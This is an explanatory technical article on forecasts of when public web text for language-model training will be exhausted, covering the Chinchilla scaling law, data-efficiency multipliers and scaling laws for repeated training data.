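# Data-efficiency multipliers and the date when public text runs out

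## What does a forecast of text exhaustion calculate?

Large language models learn by predicting text, most of which people wrote and put on the public web. The amount of text in the largest training runs has grown far faster than the amount people write, so one training set should eventually be as large as all the usable text there is. Researchers call that point exhaustion, and a widely cited forecast puts it around 2028. Better data efficiency would delay it. A training method that lets a model learn more from the same text has an effect like that of adding text, and its inventors often describe it in terms such as "worth five times more data". That factor of five is a data multiplier. How many years it delays exhaustion depends on what the forecasters counted as supply and demand.

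### Tokens, loss and the Chinchilla law

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, one token is about 0.8 words. During training, the model predicts each next token. Its loss is its average prediction error on text that the developers held back from training, so a lower loss is better. An epoch is one full pass over the training set. U is the number of distinct tokens in the set, and D is the total number of tokens the model reads in training, including repeats, so four epochs give D = 4U.

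Loss falls in a regular way as models and training sets grow. A scaling law is a fitted formula for that fall. The one behind the exhaustion forecast is the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. A, B, α and β are fitted constants.

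Training costs about 6ND floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), six for each parameter and token. With a fixed budget, then, a developer who doubles the model must halve the text. The lowest loss lies where a bit more compute spent on either side would buy the same improvement. Since α and β are close to each other, the best policy is to grow N and D together, each roughly with the square root of compute, and in the Chinchilla fit the right proportion is about 20 tokens per parameter. Putting N = D/20 into C = 6ND gives the text that a compute-optimal run of C FLOP needs:

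D = √(20C/6)

A hundred times more compute therefore calls for ten times more text.

### The supply line

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues first forecast when public text would run out in *Will we run out of data?* (2022), and the numbers here come from the version they rebuilt in June 2024. They start with the indexed web, the part that search engines can reach, and use the size of Google's index as a proxy for its size. They estimate that the index holds about 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 to 1,200 billion. The average page in Common Crawl, an open archive of scraped web pages, has about 7,000 bytes of plain text. At four bytes per token, multiplying these estimates gives about 440 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues instead treat each input as a probability distribution and simulate the product, which gives a median of 510 trillion tokens and an interval from 130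 to 2,100 trillion. Most of that spread comes from uncertainty about the page count.

As a check, they also estimated how much text internet users produce each year, which was 180 to 500 trillion tokens in 2024, and added up the yearly totals. The result for the whole web is 3,100 trillion tokens, which is an upper bound because it includes the parts closed to search engines.

Much of the indexed web is junk, but there is no accepted measure of text quality. The forecast therefore relies on other groups' filtering experiments to estimate, with 95% confidence, that developers can use between 10 and 40% of deduplicated web text without hurting the model much. Keeping a fifth leaves about 100 trillion tokens.

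The last adjustment is for repetition. Training a model on the same text more than once can still improve it, and according to a law that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted in 2023, repetition can add at most between 3 and 15 times the original text. Villalobos and colleagues cut the upper end to 5 because a gain of 15 would take very many epochs, and developers usually run between one and four. With a multiplier of about 4, 100 trillion tokens count as about 400 trillion.

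The stock in the forecast, S from here on, already includes one data multiplier. The forecasters' own inputs imply around 100 trillion tokens of good public text, and the rest of the 400 trillion in S comes from counting repeated training on them. Applying a gain from repetition to S therefore counts that gain twice. A better training method postpones the date only by what it adds beyond ordinary repetition.

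### The demand line and the crossing

Villalobos and colleagues made two projections of demand and mixed them. One extrapolates the past growth of training sets. They fitted a line to the logarithm of training-set size for about 80 large language models from papers published between 2010 and 2024, and found growth of 0.38 orders of magnitude (OOM, factors of ten) a year, or about 2.4 times (95% interval 0.27 to 0.48 OOM). The line starts from roughly 10 trillion tokens in 2024. Meta's Llama 3 had used 15 trillion by then. OpenAI and Google had not published figures for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, but the estimated compute of about 5e25 FLOP (a 5 followed by 25 zeros) would correspond to 13 trillion tokens under the formula above.

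The other projection is based on compute. The authors took an earlier forecast of the largest training run in each year, which allows for limits on spending, and converted compute (C) into the amount of text (D) with D = √(20C/6). The result follows the historical projection until around 2030 and then falls below it. They averaged the probability distributions of the two projections with equal weight, so the possible slowdown in compute extends the forecast's range toward later dates.

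The central date needs only one line of arithmetic. Demand starts at 10 trillion tokens and grows by g = 0.38 OOM a year; it meets the stock after

log10(S / 10 trillion) / g years.

With S at 400 trillion tokens, the distance is a factor of 40, or 1.6 OOM. At 0.38 OOM a year, covering it takes 4.2 years, which puts the crossing in 2028. A compute-optimal run on 400 trillion tokens takes about 5e28 FLOP, which matches the paper's figure. Varying the inputs roughly reproduces the published range of 2026 to 2032. A stock of 100 trillion puts the crossing in the second half of 2026, and a stock of 1,000 trillion, with training sets growing at the slow end of their range, puts it in 2031. Growth of the web has little effect on the date. The paper's range is 0 to 10% a year, and even 10% adds only 0.04 OOM a year to the stock.

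The summary on the website of Epoch AI, the research institute behind the forecast, estimates the stock differently, at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024, *Will we run out of data?*). Neither document explains the difference. The most likely explanation is that 300 trillion is the stock in 2024 and 400 trillion is the stock at the crossing, since four years of growth at 7% would raise 300 trillion to about 400 trillion. The summary also uses a slightly different repetition allowance (2 to 5 times), which could explain the gap instead. Either way, the difference shifts the crossing by only four months on the trend line.

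The same summary shows that a large increase in the estimated stock of text can delay the exhaustion date by only a few years. The 2022 version of the forecast had high-quality text running out by 2024, from an estimated stock of about 10 trillion tokens. The revised forecast counted well-filtered web text as equal in quality to books and papers, which multiplied the estimate by five, and then added an allowance for repetition. The estimated stock grew by a factor of 10 to 25, and the new date was four years later, though some of the methods also changed between versions.

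The assumption of compute-optimal training looks weakest. A company that serves a model to millions of people would rather train a smaller model for longer, because each answer then costs less. Villalobos and colleagues call this overtraining and measure it against the Chinchilla fit of 20 tokens per parameter. Overtraining by a factor of 5 takes √5, or 2.2 times, as much text for the same compute, and brings the crossing forward to 2027. A factor of 100 brings it forward to 2025. Llama 3-70B was trained on about 210 tokens per parameter, counting any repeats, so it was overtrained by a factor of about 10.

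### What would happen at exhaustion?

In the forecast, exhaustion is the year in which the largest single training set equals S. After that, developers can still train on the same text, but they can no longer add text in step with compute.

The Chinchilla law shows how much models can still improve once the stock of text is used up. If D is fixed at S and the model grows without limit, the second term, the model penalty, shrinks to zero and the loss approaches E + B/S^β. In their summary, Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this "undertraining" can give at most the equivalent of two more orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling before progress flattens out. In a balanced run, the model penalty and the data penalty are about equal, so removing the first halves the reducible loss. With exponents near 0.3, the same halving in a balanced run would take ten times the text and ten times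 the parameters, and so a hundred times the compute, or two orders of magnitude. Only an infinitely large model would achieve the full gain, and real developers would spend more and more on ever smaller improvements.

AI developers could also train on text from social media platforms and messaging apps. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that these hold around one quadrillion tokens each and that using them would delay exhaustion by about a year and a half. They doubt this will happen, because the messages are private, the quality is lower and the platforms belong to rival companies. Paying people to write is not a solution either. Ten million people typing all day for a year would produce 70 trillion words and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

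The forecasters do not expect AI progress to stop when the two lines cross. They think that text written by models, data from other domains and better data efficiency will probably make up for the missing text. The lines include none of these. The 2028 date assumes that developers continue as before, and a data multiplier is one way that assumption could fail.

### Where the inputs stand in 2026

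The largest disclosed training sets have hardly grown since the spring of 2025. Epoch AI's table of models lists 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen3 (April 2025), more than double the 15 trillion for Llama 3 a year earlier. Meta reported about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, which also learns from images. The 2026 training sets are no larger. DeepSeek (2026) trained the larger version of its V4 on 33 trillion tokens, Meituan trained *LongCat-2.0* on a little over 35 trillion, and Microsoft AI trained the base model in *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) on 30 trillion, plus 3.55 trillion in a later phase. The forecast's trend line gives 24 trillion tokens for 2025 and 58 trillion for 2026, so the largest disclosed sets were above it last year and are well below it now. The scenario of hundredfold overtraining, in which text would run out in 2025, has not come about.

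These are models whose makers publish the size of their training data. Ul Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the documentation of 41 openly released models and model groups and found the size for 37 of them. They did not cover closed models, and the newest ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could have been trained on much more data. Epoch's table lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but it gives no basis for that figure and lists 23 trillion for the smaller model released the same day, so it is safer to leave the gpt-oss-120b entry out.

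Epoch AI now also gives a faster growth rate for language datasets, 3.7 times a year (0.57 OOM) compared with 2.4 times in the forecast. Starting from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, datasets growing at that rate would reach about 137 trillion tokens in 2026 and exceed the stock of public text before the end of that year. No disclosed dataset is close to that size. The faster rate covers a long history that includes many tiny early datasets. The older rate looks like a better guide to the next two years, though if anything it is too high.

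Growth in training compute, however, is consistent with the forecast's date of 2028. Epoch AI's key findings put the growth of frontier training compute at about 5 times a year since 2020, with xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run at about 5e26 FLOP. Since the text requirement grows with the square root of compute, this implies 2.2 times more text a year, or 0.35 OOM, close to the forecast's 0.38. Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and used a hundredth of the 5e28 FLOP at the crossing. At 5 times a year, compute would grow by that factor of 100 in just under three years, reaching the crossing in 2028. Growth may slow before then, because longer training runs have provided about a third of it since 2018, and Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach nine months around 2027, after which extending them would no longer make economic sense. Developers could respond by buying more chips.

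Training compute has grown as the forecast predicted, but the dataset sizes that anyone can check have stopped growing. Both can be true because the open models' training sets are large due to overtraining, which means using more tokens than is compute-optimal. Microsoft's model is a mixture of experts, in which only some of the parameters (here 35 billion out of a trillion) work on any one token. It read about 860 tokens per active parameter, counting repeats. Its main training phase took about 6e24 FLOP by the 6ND rule, roughly one-eightieth of Grok 4's compute. A compute-optimal ordinary dense model would have used under 5 trillion tokens with the same compute.

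Token totals are also a loose measure of how much human text a model has consumed. They depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. *Motif 3* (2026) estimates that its 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion in any of the tokenizers it compared. The totals may also include text from other models. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) says that over 8 trillion synthetic tokens were generated for a training set of 17 trillion.

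The totals also include repeated tokens, as Microsoft AI's unusually full account of its data shows. The company used no text generated by language models and had 29.2 trillion unique tokens, including code, after filtering and deduplication. That is less than a third of the 100 trillion that the forecast implies, though a single company with its own rules on licences and quality will not have gathered everything. Microsoft trained its model on 30 trillion tokens, drawn unevenly from this collection. The model saw the mathematics 5.3 times on average and the code 2.2 times, but only about half of the general web text and 6% of the remaining multilingual text. In total, it saw at most 17 trillion distinct tokens. Mathematics is already scarce enough that Microsoft repeated it, with a limit of eight passes over any dataset, while trillions of tokens of ordinary web text went unused.

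## What does it mean to say that a method is worth several times more text?

A data multiplier is how many times as much text a reference training recipe would need to match a new method's loss. Suppose the new method reaches a certain loss with 200 million unique tokens, and the reference recipe would need a billion to do as well. The new method's effective data is then a billion tokens, and dividing that by the 200 million it actually used gives a data multiplier m of five.

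### Calculating the multiplier

Researchers train the reference recipe on a few amounts of text and fit a curve to the losses, because they can't keep trying amounts until one run matches the new method's loss. They then find the number of tokens at which the curve reaches that loss and divide it by U.

The curve usually has the same shape as the data term of the Chinchilla law:

L(U) = E + B/U^β

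Solving for U gives the text that the reference recipe needs to reach any loss L, which is (B/(L − E))^(1/β). To get m, take this amount for the new method's loss and divide it by the amount for the reference's own loss. B cancels:

m = ((L_ref − E)/(L_new − E))^(1/β)

L_ref and L_new are the losses of the two methods on the same U tokens. Papers on data efficiency often write the exponent β as α.

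*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) provides the losses for a worked example. The researchers trained small models on 200 million tokens of web text. Their reference recipe reached a loss of 3.75, and they projected 3.17 for their best method. If E is 1.9 and β is 0.235, both within the ranges they fitted, the reference loss is 1.85 above E and the best method's is 1.27 above it. Raising the ratio of these, 1.46, to the power 1/0.235 gives an m of about 5. A simpler method with a projected loss of 3.43 has an m of about 2.2. Kim and colleagues report 5.17 and 2.29 from their own fit.

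A drop from 3.75 to 3.17 is worth five times the text because β is small. Doubling the text removes only 15% of the reference recipe's excess over E, so matching the better method's 31% reduction takes more than two doublings.

The formula holds only if the reference recipe follows the fitted curve from U to mU tokens. In the example, the recipe was trained on up to 1.6 billion tokens and the match lies at about one billion, so the curve did not have to be extrapolated to larger amounts of text. Both losses must also be measured on the same held-out text with the same tokenizer. Finally, L_new must be above E, the loss at which the reference recipe flattens out. Otherwise, no amount of text would let the reference match the new method, and m would have no finite value. Even then, m describes one corpus size, and it stays the same at other sizes only if the new method's curve has the same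 E and β as the reference curve.

### Which text does the multiplier apply to?

The idea goes back to research on transfer, where a model learns from one kind of text and then uses what it learned on another. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues trained models on English and then on a small amount of Python code. They compared these with models of the same size trained only on Python. The "effective data transferred" is the extra Python that the Python-only models would have needed to reach the same loss. For a model of 40 million parameters trained on 300,000 characters of Python, it was about a thousand times the amount of Python the model had read.

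Hernandez and colleagues defined their multiplier as the sum of the real and transferred Python, divided by the real Python. When Python was scarce, having ten times more of it cut the multiplier by a factor of about 6.6, according to their fit. When Python was plentiful, the smallest models did better without the English, so their multiplier was below one. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) points out that the experiments covered only transfer from English to Python and did not vary the amount of English. But Hernandez and colleagues suggested using effective data to compare architectures and algorithms, which is close to how researchers use it now.

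Kotha and Liang (2026) describe the procedure in an appendix to *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*. They choose a reference recipe, fit a power law to its losses, and use the curve to convert any other method's loss into effective data. They divide one method's effective data by another's, so the reference curve serves only as a common scale. Their experiments used 4 million tokens of a target text (mathematics, code or instructions) in training runs of 4 billion tokens. Mixing general web text back in while the model learned the target text made the target tokens worth up to 1.87 times as much.

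That 1.87 applies only to the 4 million target tokens. The denominator leaves out the billions of tokens of web text in the same runs, just as it left out the English for the Python models. Such a multiplier is useful to a developer who is short of mathematics or Basque text but has plenty of other text. It does not apply to the whole text stock S, because it leaves the use of most of that stock uncounted. A multiplier for S has to count every human-written token that the method uses.

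### How errors in the loss affect the multiplier

Since 1/β is more than four, small errors in the loss become larger errors in m. If the new method's loss is off by a small amount δ, the relative error in m is roughly

δ / (β(L_new − E))

In the example, an error of 0.02 changes m by about 7%, which gives a range from 4.6 to 5.3. An error of this size is realistic, because when Kim and colleagues repeated the projection behind the 3.43 with three random seeds, the results differed by up to 0.02. They did not run this test for the 3.17, which depends on two extrapolations, the second based on the first. They advise readers to treat all these projected losses as rough estimates.

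The same error matters much more when the loss is close to E. If the new method is only 0.2 above E, a loss that is 0.02 too low inflates m by 57%, and one that is 0.02 too high reduces it by a third. Large training runs are probably this close to E. If the curve in the example held that far, the reference recipe would come within 0.2 of E at about 2.6 trillion tokens, less than a tenth the size of the largest disclosed training sets.

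An error in E can also change the multiplier a lot. Suppose a method lowers the loss by 0.1. Starting from a loss of 3.75, that is worth 1.3 times more text, but starting from 2.2 it is worth 5.6 times more. If E is really 1.96 instead of 1.9, the 5.6 becomes 9.9, while the multiplier of 5 in the original example rises only to 5.3. Kim and colleagues fitted values of E between 1.89 and 1.96 for their three recipes, so an error of this size is plausible.

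Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained a model with 59 million parameters for two passes over 25 billion tokens. According to their curve for fresh text, the result was as good as one pass over 46.2 billion fresh tokens, so m was 1.85 relative to a single pass. The final loss was 1.0308 bits per byte, a unit that does not depend on the tokenizer, and they treat differences under 0.002 as unresolved. Changing the loss by up to 0.002 in either direction, about 0.2%, gives values of m between 1.6 and 2.1.

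A multiplier without an error range means little for large runs. A better estimate requires several runs of both methods and a reference curve with measured points close to where the two methods perform equally well.

### What else changes the number?

**The reference recipe.** A poorly tuned reference makes any new method look good. Kotha and Liang found an extreme case in the learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of the parameter adjustments at each stage of training. Lowering the rate only in the last tenth of training, rather than throughout, made their mathematical text worth 28 times as much. That figure is rough, because their reference runs spanned only a factor of 16 in target text and a ratio of 28 requires extrapolating beyond that range. It still illustrates the problem, since the schedule was already known and anyone could have used it in the reference.

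Their results for code show how much the choice of baseline matters. Mixing in web text was worth 1.5 times more code compared with a baseline that already had the better schedule. That baseline was worth 9.9 times more code than standard fine-tuning, so the final method would have a multiplier of about 15 against standard fine-tuning.

Whether the reference recipe repeats its text also matters for the exhaustion date. Chai and Xiong use a single pass as the reference, so their multiplier of 1.85 is the value of repetition itself, which is already included in S in the forecast. Kim and colleagues let the reference recipe repeat the text as many times as helped, so their multiplier of 5 comes on top of repetition and is closer to what the forecast needs.

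Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that larger models learn more from the same amount of text. If the new method uses a larger model than the reference, part of its multiplier comes from size. If the reference has a fixed size, its loss also levels off at E + A/N^α instead of E, because more text cannot make up for too few parameters.

The multiplier can depend heavily on whether the reference model's size is fixed. Suppose a new method halves the reducible loss of a balanced run. A reference model of fixed size would need infinite text to match it, since its model penalty alone is already that large, so the multiplier is infinite. If the reference model can grow along with the text, the multiplier is only about ten.

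Kotha and Liang kept the model size at 150 million parameters for both methods, which isolates the effect of the training schedule. Kim and colleagues chose the best model size for the reference recipe at each amount of text. Their comparison is fairer for forecasting when text will run out, because a developer short of text can still build a larger model.

The two projected losses in the worked example, 3.43 and 3.17, are limits that fitted curves predict for unlimited compute, not losses measured on trained models. The best single model that Kim and colleagues trained had a multiplier of 2.09, compared with 2.29 at the limit. Their best combination of five models had a multiplier of 3.75, compared with 5.17 at the limit, so more than a quarter of the headline figure is extrapolation.

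The way researchers fit the reference curve can change the conclusion. Chai and Xiong measured a separate curve for each model size and found that repeated tokens were generally worth more when training used more tokens per parameter, counting repeats. When they fitted one formula to all their runs and worked backwards from it, the trend disappeared. The formula's predictions for some losses were off by a few thousandths of a bit per byte, which was enough to hide the trend on the flat part of the curve.

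A data-efficiency multiplier can be based on loss or on benchmark scores. Most researchers use loss because it changes smoothly. Kotha and Liang's small models did no better than chance on benchmarks, so benchmark scores could not have distinguished their methods. But people care about what a model can do, and multipliers based on benchmark scores can be very different from those based on loss.

The largest multiplier that Kim and colleagues report, 17.5, is of this kind. They trained eight copies of an existing model, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Together the copies averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, while a single copy trained on the full set of 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. This comparison has the advantage of needing no fitted curve, but the single copy was a weak reference. It was trained without a smaller batch size (the amount of text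 processed before each adjustment) or repeated passes, which had raised the score of one copy trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%. The count also leaves out the text that Meta originally used to train Llama. It would be a mistake to apply the 17.5 to S.

### Saving text, time and compute

Training can get faster without needing less text. Faster chips or better code can shorten a training run without changing what the model learns from each token, so m stays at 1. A better optimizer, the rule for adjusting the parameters, might reach the same loss after half as many tokens. If the model reads each token once, this also halves the text it needs, and m is 2 relative to a single-pass reference. But a developer with little text can run the old optimizer over the same tokens again. If the second pass closes most of the gap, the new optimizer mainly saves time and only slightly reduces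 the text needed.

A compute saving is the factor by which a method reduces the FLOP needed to reach a given loss. It can be below one even when m is well above one. The model trained twice on 25 billion tokens had a data multiplier of 1.85, but it processed 50 billion tokens to match the result of training on 46.2 billion fresh tokens, so it used about 8% more compute. An ensemble is a clearer case, since training five models on the same text takes five times as much compute as training one and uses no additional text.

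The Chinchilla law shows how the savings fit together. Suppose a new method makes each token worth m tokens and each parameter worth n parameters. Its loss is

L = E + A/(nN)^α + B/(mD)^β

To reach this loss, the reference recipe can use nN parameters and mD tokens. That costs 6 × nN × mD FLOP, while the new method costs 6ND. The new method therefore saves compute by a factor of

m × n

A method with m = 5 and n = 2 would reduce compute by a factor of ten. The rule assumes that both methods read their text once, have the same E and exponents, and use the same compute per parameter and token. If the new method takes several passes over its text, the saving is mn divided by the number of passes. For the two-pass model, n is 1 and m is 1.85, which gives 0.92, consistent with the 8% of extra compute.

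The two multipliers have opposite effects on the demand for text. The reference recipe does best with 20 tokens per parameter, so the new method does best when mD is 20 times nN, or at 20n/m tokens per parameter. With C = 6ND, a compute-optimal run then needs

D = √(20C/6 × n/m)

This is the forecasters' formula for text demand with an additional factor of n/m. If m is 5 and n is 1, the best ratio drops to 4 tokens per parameter, and a run with a given amount of compute needs √5 (about 2.2) times less text. Demand falls by less than a factor of five because the developer uses some of the saving to train a larger model, which reaches a lower loss. It would fall by a factor of five only if the developer kept the model the same size and accepted the old loss.

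Improvements that save parameters have the opposite effect. With n = 5 and m = 1, the same compute is best spent on a smaller model and 2.2 times more text, so text would run out sooner. Both cases save a factor of five in compute, so a report that a new algorithm cuts training compute by a factor of five is not enough to tell whether text will last longer.

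## How much fresh text is repeated text worth?

Training on the same text again is the simplest way to get more out of it, and the forecast of when public text will run out already includes this repetition. Here the multiplier m compares several passes over a corpus with a single pass over fresh text. Published estimates of m mostly agree for up to four passes, but they differ by a factor of ten for many passes or for models with 100 billion parameters or more.

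### A discount on every pass

The standard law comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, who published a journal version in 2025. They start from the idea that a model rereading a text has already learned part of what the text can teach. Suppose each pass is worth a fraction 1 − δ of the pass before it, and let R be the number of extra epochs, so that a run of four epochs has R = 3. The effective data, D′, is then

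D′ = U + (1 − δ)U + (1 − δ)²U + … + (1 − δ)^R U

This is a geometric series, and it adds up to

D′ = U + U × (1 − δ)/δ × (1 − (1 − δ)^R)

With more and more passes, the last bracket approaches 1. The repeats can therefore add at most (1 − δ)/δ times the corpus, which is the saturation ceiling R*. When δ is small, (1 − δ)^R is close to exp(−R/R*), and the law takes its usual form:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − exp(−R/R*))

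Dividing by U gives the multiplier:

m = 1 + R* × (1 − exp(−R/R*))

For the first few repeats, m is close to 1 + R, so a repeated token counts almost as much as a fresh one. After many repeats, m levels off at 1 + R*. Muennighoff and colleagues predict the loss by replacing D with D′ in the Chinchilla law.

They also discount excess parameters. In the Chinchilla law, a larger model lowers the loss by the same amount whether it trains on one token or a billion, which can't be right. They therefore calculate the best model size for a single pass over U tokens and give parameters beyond that size diminishing value, with a separate limit on their total contribution.

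### The runs behind the law

To fit the two ceilings, Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. The models had up to 8.7 billion parameters and trained on up to 900 billion tokens. In some experiments, they fixed the unique text at 100 million, 400 million or 1.5 billion tokens and varied the model size and the number of epochs. In others, they fixed the compute and replaced more and more of the fresh text with repeats. The fit used 182 of the runs and gave an R* of 15.4 for data and 5.3 for parameters. An R* of 15.4 means each pass is worth about 94% as much as the one before.

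| Epochs | Multiplier m | Average value of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 10.6 | 0.64 |
| 32 | 14.3 | 0.43 |
| Limit | 16.4 | 0 |

The best-known result from these experiments is that training on the same text for up to four epochs raises the loss very little compared with training on the same amount of fresh text. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained for one epoch on 178 billion tokens. A smaller model also did about as well on 19 language tasks after four epochs as it did with fresh text.

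But in the loss formula that Muennighoff and colleagues used, a 0.5% gap in loss corresponds to about 17% fewer tokens, so the four passes were worth about 3.3 times the corpus. That is less than the 3.7 in the table, but still most of the value of four times as much fresh text.

### When repetition does harm

Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledge that their law can't predict overfitting, in which a model trained for enough passes starts to memorize its training text and predicts unseen text less well. D′ never falls as R rises, so the predicted loss can only improve or level off. Some of their own models did overfit, including ones trained for 44 epochs, and they left the outliers they could identify out of the fit.

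Chai and Xiong show that no choice of R* could fix this. Any law that treats repeated text as a discounted amount of fresh text must predict a loss between that of one pass over U tokens and that of one pass over D fresh tokens. Of the 80 repeated runs for which they had also trained the same model once on the same text, 21 ended up worse than the single pass.

The remedy in Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, is to count every repeated token in full and charge for overfitting separately:

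L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × R × N/U

Here P is a fitted constant. Each extra epoch lowers the third term and raises the fourth, so at some point the loss starts to rise. The fourth term grows faster when the model is large relative to its unique text.

Lovelace and colleagues trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of web text, for up to 16 epochs. They fitted the first three terms to the single-pass runs, then held those terms fixed while fitting the penalty to the repeated runs. Their law explained 95% of the variation in loss among the repeated runs, compared with 58% for the older law with its ceiling refitted. A version with four constants, which lets the penalty rise faster than in proportion to R, explained 99%. The law with the penalty also fitted Muennighoff and colleagues' published runs better than the older law, explaining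 94% of the variation compared with 84%.

Lovelace and colleagues also tested which of the two laws better chooses model size and number of epochs. For 500 million unique tokens and 2e19 FLOP, the older law recommends a model with 950 million parameters trained for seven epochs, while the four-constant penalty recommends 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. They trained both, and the larger model had a clearly lower perplexity (the exponential of the loss), 17.7 against 19.3. The larger model also did better at the two other budgets they tried.

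The size of the penalty depends on the training recipe. Weight decay, a common technique that pulls a model's parameters toward zero during training, makes memorizing harder. Raising it to ten times the usual strength cut P from 0.023 to 0.007. It also made single-pass training slightly worse, so it helps only when a developer repeats the text a lot.

All these laws assume that a developer repeats the whole corpus equally often, but real training sets contain some text many times and most of it once. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied that case by filling 10% of the training tokens with copies from a small pool. For a model with 344 million parameters, the damage peaked at about 155 copies of a pool of 4.5 million tokens. Fewer copies of a larger pool did less harm, and so did more copies of a smaller one. At the peak,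 the model did only as well as one trained on fresh text with two-thirds of the compute. That compute figure rests on a curve through just six runs, but the peak in the loss appeared at every model size.

The value of repeated text also depends on the order of the repeats and the kind of text. Chai and Xiong found that training on each part of a corpus several times in a row is far worse than repeating it once per epoch. Heavy repetition also hurt performance more on code than on books. A single m for "four epochs" therefore assumes well-spaced repeats of ordinary text.

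### One law, several ceilings

Even where the older law fits well, its ceiling is not a fixed property of text. The table shows R* from five fits of the same formula and the resulting multipliers.

| Runs and fitting method | R* | m at 4 epochs | m at 16 epochs | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 runs, published fit | 15.4 | 3.7 | 10.6 | 16.4 |
| 2023 runs, no discount on parameters | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
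| 2023 runs, single-pass curve refitted | 23.8 | 3.8 | 12.1 | 24.8 |
| 2026 runs, usual weight decay | 7.8 | 3.5 | 7.6 | 8.8 |
| 2026 runs, strong weight decay | 14.0 | 3.7 | 10.2 | 15.0 |

Muennighoff and colleagues reported the first two values, which are probably the source of the forecast's range of 3 to 15. The other three are from Lovelace and colleagues.

The differences within the 2023 runs come largely from the curve for fresh text. Muennighoff and colleagues took this curve from DeepMind's C4 experiments instead of fitting it to their own single-pass runs. Lovelace and colleagues found that the DeepMind curve explained 71% of the variation in those runs, while a refitted curve explained 99%. With the refitted curve, the discount on excess parameters nearly disappeared, which suggests that it had mainly been compensating for errors in the DeepMind curve.

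This also reversed the advice on how to spend extra compute when text is scarce. The published law favoured more epochs, whereas the refitted law favours larger models. One large experiment does support Muennighoff and colleagues. With 25 billion unique tokens, their recommended model beat the one the Chinchilla law suggested, despite having 27% fewer parameters.

The choice of fit matters little for ordinary practice, since four of the five fits give a value of m between 3.5 and 3.8 at four epochs. But estimates of its limit range from about 4 to 25, because few runs went far enough to show where the gains stop without also overfitting.

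### Does the ceiling fall as models grow?

The largest challenge to a constant R* comes from Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*. They kept the older formula but let the ceiling vary with the model size and the number of unique tokens per parameter:

R* = K × (U/N)^ρ × N^σ

The experiments used models of 14 to 600 million parameters, trained on 30 million to 30 billion unique tokens for up to 64 epochs with tuned weight decay. For repetition, the fitted values were ρ = −0.42, σ = −0.41 and ln K = 10.93. Both exponents, ρ and σ, are negative, so the ceiling falls as models grow and as they get more text per parameter. Letting the ceiling vary reduced the error in predicting the logarithm of the loss on held-out runs from 0.028 to 0.020.

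At 20 unique tokens per parameter, this fit gives an R* of 11 for a model with 50 million parameters and 4 for one with 600 million. Extended to 100 billion parameters, it gives 0.5, so the corpus and all its repeats would be worth at most 1.5 times as much fresh text as the corpus contains. At a trillion parameters, the limit would be 1.2 times.

Because ρ and σ are nearly equal, N almost drops out of the formula, and the ceiling depends mainly on the size of the corpus, roughly as U^−0.42. The larger models have lower ceilings in this calculation because they also have larger corpora. The exhaustion forecast implies 100 trillion tokens of good public text. For a corpus of that size, the fit gives a ceiling of about 1.1 for any very large model, whereas the forecast allowed for up to 5.

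The decline inside the tested range is better supported than the values far outside it. A model of 100 billion parameters is about 170 times larger than the largest one in the experiments. The 95% interval for σ runs from −0.55 to −0.35. With an R* of 4 at 600 million parameters, this range alone puts the limit at 100 billion parameters between 1.2 and 1.7. The law's predictions also differ from the measured losses of the repeated runs by about 3.5% on average, several times the 0.5% gap that was worth 17% of the text in the older experiments.

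Qin and colleagues fitted a separate ceiling for paraphrased text. They had a 1.7-billion-parameter language model rewrite each document up to 16 times, for example as questions, a table or a list of frequently asked questions, and trained once on the originals and paraphrases together. This worked very well for tiny models but badly for larger ones. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, the ceiling for paraphrases falls from 18 at 50 million parameters to 0.7 at 600 million, and repeating the originals works better than paraphrasing them above roughly 100 million. If the fit is extended to 7 billion parameters, paraphrases add almost nothing.

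This result may be due more to the particular rewriter than to rewriting in general. A large model learns little from text written by a much smaller one, and a stronger rewriter could produce a quite different curve. The count of unique tokens also excludes the text the rewriter was trained on, and the compute figures exclude the compute used to generate the paraphrases.

### Reading the value off measured curves

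Chai and Xiong avoided fitting a law for the value of repeats and read it off their measured fresh-text curves, one for each of five model sizes from 23 to 361 million parameters. They then asked after how many epochs the repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as fresh ones. The answer was close to

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 epochs

where D includes the repeats. It barely changed with model size. Measured values rose from 4 to 5 epochs at up to 20 tokens per parameter to between 10 and 12 epochs at 300.

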